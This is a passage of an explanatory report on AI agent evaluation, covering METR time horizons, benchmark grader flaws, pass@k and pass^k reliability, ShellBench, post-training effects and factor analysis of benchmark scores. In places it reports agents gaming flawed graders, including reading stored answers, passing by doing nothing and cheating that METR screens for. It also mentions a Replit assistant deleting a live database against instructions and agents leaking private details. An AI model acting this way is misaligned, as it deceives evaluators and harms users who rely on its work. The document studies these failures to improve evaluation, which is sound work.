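The horizons are less certain than the trend. METR's revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how errors in the human times would affect the results. If the times were all too long or all too short, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about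 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, as expected, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes people. It found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time and rises fairly steadily after that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

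### What the tests leave out

All of these tests fix the request at the start. In real work, clients change their minds, and a good employee notices when a request no longer makes sense and asks about it. An agent in AA-Briefcase can't ask, and AutomationBench-AA grades only the data, so a clear explanation or a sensible question earns no credit. METR acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and goals that an algorithm can't score, and that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

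The professionals in METR's comparison also lack context, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR has begun to test work that programs can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does similar work itself, so its staff are unusually well qualified to judge these tasks, though they may also be unusually demanding. Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where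 none of six models did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it sets for employees.

The writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside those companies. For an 80 percent success rate, he puts the best benchmark horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

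The exact ratios deserve little weight. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from a composite index of other benchmarks, not a METR measurement, and as the example above shows, an 80 percent horizon can be far shorter than a 50 percent one. Some of the companies' internal requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum, whereas testers try to remove impossible tasks from benchmarks. But only a very large error could account for a hundredfold difference, and METR's own results with messier tasks point in the same direction.

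### How flawed graders change scores

Agentic tests can give wrong results even for the work they cover. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding the flaws that cause this, covering task validity, outcome validity and how results are reported. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the agent completed the task. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

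The airline section of τ-bench, a customer service test, is the clearest case of an agent passing tasks by doing nothing. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies also passes. This agent scored 38 percent, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35. AutomationBench-AA avoids the problem by giving points only for objectives met.

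In KernelBench, models write programs for graphics chips, and a grader compares the programs' output with that of a correct version. Weak tests overstated models' success by 31 percentage points. One of the functions tested, relu, turns every negative number into zero, so a test that used only negative numbers would pass a program that always returns zero. The benchmark also left correct answers in the chip's memory, where a submitted program could read them. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs.

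Flaws in a benchmark can also lower scores. The simulated websites in WebArena, a test of web browsing, limited how many requests an agent could send, which stopped some agents from finishing. Earlier researchers found that graders with unstated assumptions about answer formats underestimated performance by 5.3 percent. A benchmark can err in both directions, since loose text matching separately inflated WebArena scores by 5.2 percent.

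The checklist includes some simple precautions. Testers can write a program that solves each task to prove that it can be solved. They can keep the answers where the agent can't reach them and erase everything left over from the previous run. They can also look for odd patterns, such as agents repeatedly failing an easy task, which may be impossible, or succeeding only on the hard tasks, which may have a shortcut. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

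A grader that works at first may become unreliable, because more capable agents find more shortcuts. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of cheating in its agents' runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. This is one reason a test that could in theory take a day usually takes METR at least one or two weeks.

### How much the harness changes a score

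The harness can also change a result when the tasks and graders stay the same. It did so for Claude Opus 4.7 on TerminalWorld, though setup failures made that comparison less clear. METR published a clearer comparison when it replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. METR ran five models on the same tasks with both.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Change |
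|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times as long as o3's with Vivaria and 2.1 times as long with Inspect.

Some of these changes are probably noise. The confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from 56 to 247 minutes with Vivaria and from 71 to 437 with Inspect, so its 34 percent rise could easily be due to chance. When METR compared success rates task by task, a more sensitive method, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both did better with Vivaria. When METR repeated the comparison on its revised tasks, o3 no longer did better with Vivaria; its horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria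 and 119 with Inspect.

METR's procedure may also keep harness effects small. Before a full test, its staff try each model on a separate set of practice tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. A buyer who connects a model to the company's existing software without that preparation could see much larger effects.

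## Reliability: succeeding once and succeeding every time

Artificial Analysis runs each AutomationBench-AA task once, so the results don't show whether an agent that handled a refund correctly would get the same refund right the next day. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and one different word early in a task can change the steps the agent takes afterwards. To measure how much results vary, testers run each task several times, and there are three common ways to score the attempts.

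### What pass@1, pass@k and pass^k measure

Suppose a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, give the standard estimates, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@1 is the chance of success on one attempt, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. A benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For a task with seven successes in ten attempts, the estimates are 70 percent for pass@1, 99 percent for pass@3 and 29 percent for pass^3. If the true chance of success on a task is p and attempts are independent, the three measures are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

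Pass@1 measures what a model can be expected to do for someone who asks once and takes the result. Pass@k measures whether it can succeed at least once in k attempts. Pass@k is useful to a mathematician who can have a program check a hundred attempted proofs and keep the one that works, but it is of little use to someone who can't tell the good attempt from the bad ones.

Pass^k shows which tasks people can leave a model to do unattended. The relevant k can be much larger than the three or eight attempts testers usually run. An agent that sorts someone's mail correctly on 99 percent of days has less than a 3 percent chance of going a year without a mistake (0.99^365).

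Two models can have the same pass@1 and be useful for quite different things:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of success | 7 attempts in 10, on every task | Every attempt on 70% of tasks, none on the rest |
| pass@1 | 70% | 70% |
| pass@8 | Over 99.9% | 70% |
| pass^8 | About 6% | 70% |

A ranking based on single attempts would show the two models tied. Model A is better for someone who can check the results, because it will solve almost any task within a few tries. Retrying doesn't help Model B, but a company can run a trial to find out which tasks the model fails and keep those for its staff.

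### Errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies within a task. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right completes only about 37 percent of 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9 percent right completes about 90 percent, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Real errors cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and 98 percent of steps right on the other half, it still averages 99 percent per step, but it completes about 57 percent of the tasks instead of 37 percent.

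Agents also repair some errors by running tests, reading error messages and trying again, but an agent that misread the request may check its work against the same misreading. Some errors can't be repaired. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to. So the 37 percent figure illustrates the risk of long tasks but isn't a forecast for any particular agent.

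### Time horizons at 80 percent

METR publishes an 80 percent time horizon alongside the 50 percent one and reads both from the same fitted curve. The agent in the previous section's example had a 50 percent horizon of two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 24 minutes, a fifth as long. If that curve held up to 99 percent, the agent's 99 percent horizon would be about 36 seconds.

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error at every step, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon, whatever that chance was. The example's curve is flatter, as one would expect if some short tasks are hard and some long ones are easy.

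METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR reports that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher levels. If so, people who need more reliability would wait longer for models that can complete tasks of a given length. With a fivefold gap between horizons and Kinniment and colleagues' estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months, the extra wait would be about eight months.

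METR's results also show that GPT-5 was much more like model B than model A on tasks near its horizon. It succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of these tasks and failed in all six on another third, so its pass^6 was about 33 percent and its pass@6 about 67 percent. If every task had been a coin toss, these figures would have been 1.6 and 98 percent. Retries would have helped on only the remaining third or so of the tasks.

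### ShellBench: three attempts at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent set of repeated attempts. To build its 100 tasks, the researchers grouped more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants by similarity and started from the largest groups. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for the evening. A saved web page lists one place as open, but an email mentions a private hire there that night. The agent has to search through 180 files to find out about the private hire.

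The November version covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. By December it had grown to 19 models and 84,600 attempts, with five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination of model, harness and effort gets three attempts at each task, and an attempt passes only if it meets every correctness and safety requirement.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | All three attempts (pass^3) |
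|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1 percent of tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, that figure would have been about 95 percent and its pass^3 about 24 percent. It too falls between models A and B, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others in about a quarter of tasks.

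Ranking by pass^3 changes the order slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra overtakes GPT-6.1 Sol by less than a point, and Claude Opus 5.5 overtakes Tencent's Hy4. The harness also affects scores. GPT-6 Astra had its best pass@1 in a harness called Pi (65.3 percent) and its best pass^3 in OpenAI's Codex (54.7 percent). Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, changing the model typically moved pass@1 by 47.9 points, and changing the harness moved it by 8.3. Among the five best models, changing the harness had a slightly larger effect than changing the model (9.6 points against 7.9), but Koc and colleagues caution that choosing those five by score narrows the gap between models.

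Price may matter more than reliability to a user who can check results. GPT-6.1 Sol cost an estimated $0.19 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra $1.10, so five attempts with Sol cost less than one with Astra.

The strict grading makes the agents look less dependable than some users would find them. On the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent left out the files behind its decision, which the task required it to name. The judge model also adds some inconsistency. In a sample of its verdicts on single requirements, it matched human graders 89.9 percent of the time, and they confirmed only 64 of its 80 fails. Wrong fails affect pass^3 most, since a single one in three attempts makes the whole task count as failed.

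Of the agent attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2 percent broke a safety requirement, for example by revealing private details. That rate should worry anyone planning to leave an agent unattended. A user who checked only whether the work was correct would miss all of these violations.

### Reliability beyond repeated success

Pass^k measures only success on repeated attempts under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure four kinds of reliability: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which they define as limited damage when something goes wrong. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, a test of research and file handling, and on τ-bench, the customer service test. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other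 26. They ran each task five times.

For repeated outcomes they use the formula

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if all runs of every task end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. An airline agent that approves the same refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Model A would score 0.16 and model B would score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, with a large gap between pass@k and pass^k. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that a model that fails a task every time gets full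 marks for consistency, so some of the small models' scores may reflect repeated failure.

To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded the requests. Most models handled the broken tools and new formats well. They differed much more on reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription."

For predictability, each model rated its confidence after finishing a task. Newer models' ratings matched their success rates better on average. But on GAIA they were no better than older models at giving higher ratings to the tasks they got right, which is what someone needs to decide which results to check.

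These results come from one harness per benchmark and don't include the models that led ShellBench. The researchers also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where they could, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than these.

### What post-training does to repeated attempts

Post-training can raise pass@1 by teaching a model to do tasks it could never do, or by making it succeed more often on tasks it could already do sometimes. Oh and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing 14 base models, which have had only pretraining, with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families and had between 3 and 35 billion weights. Each made up to 128 attempts at every task in three agentic benchmarks.

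Base models have trouble formatting commands correctly, so the researchers gave them a light harness with a simple prompt and a more lenient command parser. On one benchmark, this raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15 to 49 percent.

The post-trained models usually did better with few attempts, but in most settings the base models overtook them as attempts increased. The change was especially large for Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

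| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on 26 percent of the tasks, but the share it never solved more than tripled. The base model overtook the post-trained model after about three attempts. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the base model still hadn't caught up after 128 attempts.

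Oh and colleagues call this cost the sharpening tax. They first calculate how much a model gains from retries, up to a limit of K attempts:

S(K) = [sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k)] / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

The tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's S(K). At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

A positive tax doesn't always mean that the model solves fewer tasks. Suppose a base model's pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are 20, 35 and 45 percent, and post-training raises them to 50, 53 and 55. S(3) falls from about 0.22 to 0.07, so the tax is about 0.15, yet the post-trained model scores higher at every number of attempts. The tax measures how much less a model gains from retries, and it can gain less because it now succeeds sooner. The WebShop table is better evidence of lost range than the count of 36 in 42.

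Changing the training method can also reduce this loss. Oh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Ordinary training raised pass@1 from 20.7 to 46.5 percent but lowered pass@128 from 76.6 to 55.0 percent. They then changed the training so that the model's choices were more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on those it had mastered. With this method, pass@1 was 61.1 percent and pass@128 was 69.7 percent. The model was more dependable than with ordinary training and lost less of its range.

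Oh and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly affects a model's reliability and does much less to enable it to solve new tasks. Their data support this for the models they tested, but they couldn't see what data the developers had used, and they switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many post-trained models normally use. The largest commercial models may also have had much heavier post-training, and some earlier work found that long training can enable a model to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

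The conclusion also depends on what counts as being able to solve a task. If capability means reliable success, a model that solves a task once in 128 attempts can't yet do it under those conditions, even if it is close. By that standard, post-training gave Gemma 4 the ability to do 26 percent of the WebShop tasks, none of which it had solved every time before. People who count a single success will say the model could already do these tasks and training only made it more reliable.

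### Whether reliability is part of capability

One argument for treating reliability as part of capability is that raising k can make pass@k look impressive. With enough attempts, even the random word-picker that Harding and Sharadin imagine would count as able to do mathematics. Reliability and capability also tend to rise together. GPT-6 Astra passed 48.8 percent of ShellBench tasks three times out of three, a higher share than the 47.0 percent that Claude Opus 5.5 passed once, and METR's two horizons have grown at similar rates.

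Rabanser and colleagues argue for treating reliability as a separate property from capability. They say that high capability guarantees reliability only in a model that never fails. Two models with equal but imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as models A and B do. Perfect accuracy is unlikely to arrive soon, because testers set harder tasks as models improve. Consistency isn't always desirable, though, since a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time isn't much use.

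The two sides are partly talking about different things. Repeated success at a task is hard to separate from being able to do it, so pass^k belongs in any account of capability. How high pass^k has to be depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which could be a good assistant if someone reviews its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

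A model can get better at recognizing when it is likely to fail, or do less damage when it does, without completing any more tasks, so these properties are better treated as separate from how often it succeeds. A pass rate doesn't measure damage, since it counts a misnamed folder and a deleted database as one failure each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result.

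## Whether capability is one thing or several

Knowledge, creative writing and multistep work have separate tests, but a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories.

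The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between test takers. If language models also have a general factor, "more capable" has a fairly definite meaning on its own; otherwise, the ability has to be specified.

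### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could have produced them. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. In one, every benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities are unrelated, so the correlations between benchmarks should be zero. In the other, a single ability g lies behind all the scores:

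score = λ × g + error

Here λ is the test's loading, which says how strongly the score depends on g, and the error covers everything else.

The single-factor version predicts that, when all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose that, across many models, a science exam correlates at 0.72 with a programming test and at 0.63 with a test of office work, and that the programming and office tests correlate at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for the exam, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for office work reproduce all three correlations (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance, or spread of scores, that the factor explains. Here g explains 81, 64 and 49 percent of the variance in the three tests, an average of about 65 percent.

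With more tests, there are more correlations than loadings, so a single factor may not fit them all. If a second office test also had a loading of 0.7, its correlation with the first should be 0.49 with a single factor. A correlation of 0.9 would suggest a separate factor for office work. Kearns (2025) applies the same reasoning to mathematics in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If a mathematics benchmark correlates no more strongly with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz, the scores are not evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

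Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie language models' performance. Kearns describes an early study in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors in a sample of 29 models and labelled them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac then tried and failed to fit categories from the theory of human abilities to 591 models, but got an acceptable fit with a general factor that accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance and a second factor that mixed reading, writing and specialist knowledge. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found only one factor in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance.

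Such percentages are hard to compare because some researchers report a factor's share of all the variance, including error, while others report its share of the common variance, the part that tests have in common. The same factor always has a larger share of the common variance.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for so much, a single number can summarise a model fairly well. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because models from different years have seldom been tested on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks become too easy, and new ones are too hard for old models. Their dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of the possible scores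 were missing.

They assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. This is the formula from educational testing again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then brings many of them within reach at once.

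Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. Suppose there are two benchmarks with a slope of 3, one with a difficulty of 2 and the other with a difficulty of 3:

| Model | Capability | Expected score on the easier benchmark | Expected score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 88% | 26% |
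| A new model | 3.00 | 95% | 50% |

For GPT-5 on the easier benchmark, 3 × (2.65 − 2) = 1.95, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.95)) is about 0.88. The last row shows how the method can compare models that have no test in common. If the new model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50 percent, its capability must be 3, and the formula gives a predicted score of 95 percent on the easier one. In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a program estimates them and the capabilities together by searching for the values that best fit all the known scores.

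The formula is simple but works quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains an average of 81 percent of the variation, and its capability estimates track METR's time horizons more closely than the typical single benchmark does. Still, Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number captures everything a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

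### The second dimension, "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a pattern in what a single number doesn't capture. He used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on.

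The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weights to benchmarks of all kinds, from science questions to programming. The second captured barely more variance than would be expected from random data. Its largest positive weights were on agentic benchmarks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and it had negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual test VPCT (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Burnham read this as "good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics" until a colleague said that the pattern described Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

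Burnham estimated the many missing scores from those of the five most similar models. Such estimates follow patterns already in the data, so they may have made both components look clearer than they are.

The mathematical weakness didn't last. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, reached 88 percent on a revised version, against about 75 percent for GPT-5.5. "Claudiness" therefore seems to describe one company's models over a couple of years, and it is not evidence that models have to be bad at mathematics to be good agents.

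### Whether agentic tests form a factor of their own

The Oxford researcher Louis Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether tests of agentic and paid work measure anything that other tests miss. He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had scores on all twelve of his benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four benchmarks were "economic": GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two customer service tests from the τ-bench family. The others covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. None tested creative writing, so the results don't show whether writing ability belongs to the same factor.

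Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. Zhu decided how many factors to keep using parallel analysis, which compares the variance each factor explains with the most that random numbers in a table of the same size would normally produce. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance, for a total of 12. The first factor explained 9.53 units, far above its threshold of 1.79. The second explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor was therefore kept, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

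Zhu also extracted three factors, although the rule didn't support this, and the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance. After he adjusted for release date, the four economic benchmarks did group on one factor. But that factor correlated at 0.67 with one of the others, so the two were only slightly distinct.

Release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the main factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts, the main factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The uncertainty range for that 14.9-point drop is −5.3 to 32.7, so release date might explain much of the factor's dominance or none of it. Zhu adapted this method from Kearns, who adjusted an older set of models for size and found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor in such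 data appears to be a stand-in for model size. Zhu used release date because the companies behind most leading models don't publish the models' sizes.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It was about as large for the other eight benchmarks, so it isn't specific to agentic work. It disappeared when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

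These two results are compatible because, with only 96 rows of data, a second factor has to be large to pass parallel analysis, while a small gain in prediction is easy to detect. However, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark in his prediction test, the other three were still among the eleven he used to predict it. Hiding all four together would better test whether exams alone can predict agentic performance.

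A September 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index separates agentic ability from scientific knowledge. Its developers modeled four abilities instead of one and gave every benchmark a loading on each. They also added human test takers, from average people to committees of experts. A single scale can't fit both humans and models, since most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and a mixture of older question-answering tests.

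This division seems sensible but depends on strong assumptions. Only 6 percent of the table of scores was filled in, so the developers had to estimate four abilities from about six scores per test taker. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. They agreed only after the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic scale. The four abilities predicted missing scores much better than a single index did. Some of that advantage probably comes from the human test takers, whom a single index was bound to fit badly, so it is unclear how much the extra abilities help in comparing models.

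### Why some researchers find no link between exams and agentic work

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion to Zhu's in *APTBench*. They compared 12 models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems with the same models' scores on agentic benchmarks, and found that most of the correlations were weak and negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 percent on MMLU were up to 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

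The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Most of the 12 scored between 80 and 90 percent on MMLU and on the mathematics test GSM8K, and correlations shrink when the scores on one test barely differ. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across models of all kinds, the expected correlation is only about 0.26 among models whose scores on the first test are a fifth as spread out. In a sample of 12 such models, the correlation would be negative by chance about one time in five. Some of the 12 also lacked scores on some tests. Because all the correlations come from the same few models, a dozen negative ones are much weaker evidence than they appear.

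Qin and colleagues also compared different versions of each model, using exam scores from the base model, before post-training, and agentic scores from the finished one. Post-training can multiply a model's agentic score, as it did for the Qwen3 model trained on terminal tasks, and developers do it in different ways. The base model's exam score can't reflect these effects.

Studies that find strong correlations can be misleading for a different reason, which is that they include models of very different ages. In this made-up example, a company releases two models each year, one with more knowledge and one that is a better agent:

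| Year | Knowledge model: exam, agentic test | Agent model: exam, agentic test |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30, 20 | 20, 30 |
| 2025 | 55, 45 | 45, 55 |
| 2026 | 80, 70 | 70, 80 |

Within each year, the model that does better on the exam does worse on the agentic test. Across all six models, however, the two tests correlate at 0.89, because models improved on both from year to year. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

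Someone deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model can therefore learn a good deal from almost any benchmark that isn't saturated, but exam scores aren't a reliable way to find the better agent among models released in the same month. So Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same period.

### Predicting agentic scores from cheaper questions

Even among recent models, well-chosen exam questions can predict agentic results. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) looked for a less expensive substitute for agentic tests. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per task, or about $600 for all 500, while most ordinary benchmark questions cost less than a cent each. For each of four agentic benchmarks, the researchers selected 100 questions from a pool of nearly 60,000, mainly by how closely models' results on a question matched their ranking on the agentic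 benchmark. They did this with 13 models, predicted the score of a 14th, and repeated the procedure until they had predicted every model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

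On average, the predictions were off by 3.8 points and put 84 percent of pairs in the right order. On SWE-bench Verified, they had the smallest error but ordered the smallest share of pairs correctly, probably because the models' scores on it are close together.

Song and colleagues succeeded where Qin and colleagues found little, partly because they picked individual questions that still separate leading models instead of relying on average scores from saturated benchmarks. They also used the same finished models for both kinds of test.

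Their success is only weak evidence that exams and agentic tasks require the same ability. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 involved images, although the benchmark is text only. Song and colleagues think the image questions were useful because they separate the best models, most of which already answer routine programming questions correctly. A question can therefore predict an agentic score without testing any skill the agentic task needs. It may stop predicting that score when developers change how they train models, and the researchers recommend periodically updating the set of models used for calibration.

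### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise or lower that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work.

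AI systems have shown both narrow and broad capability. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

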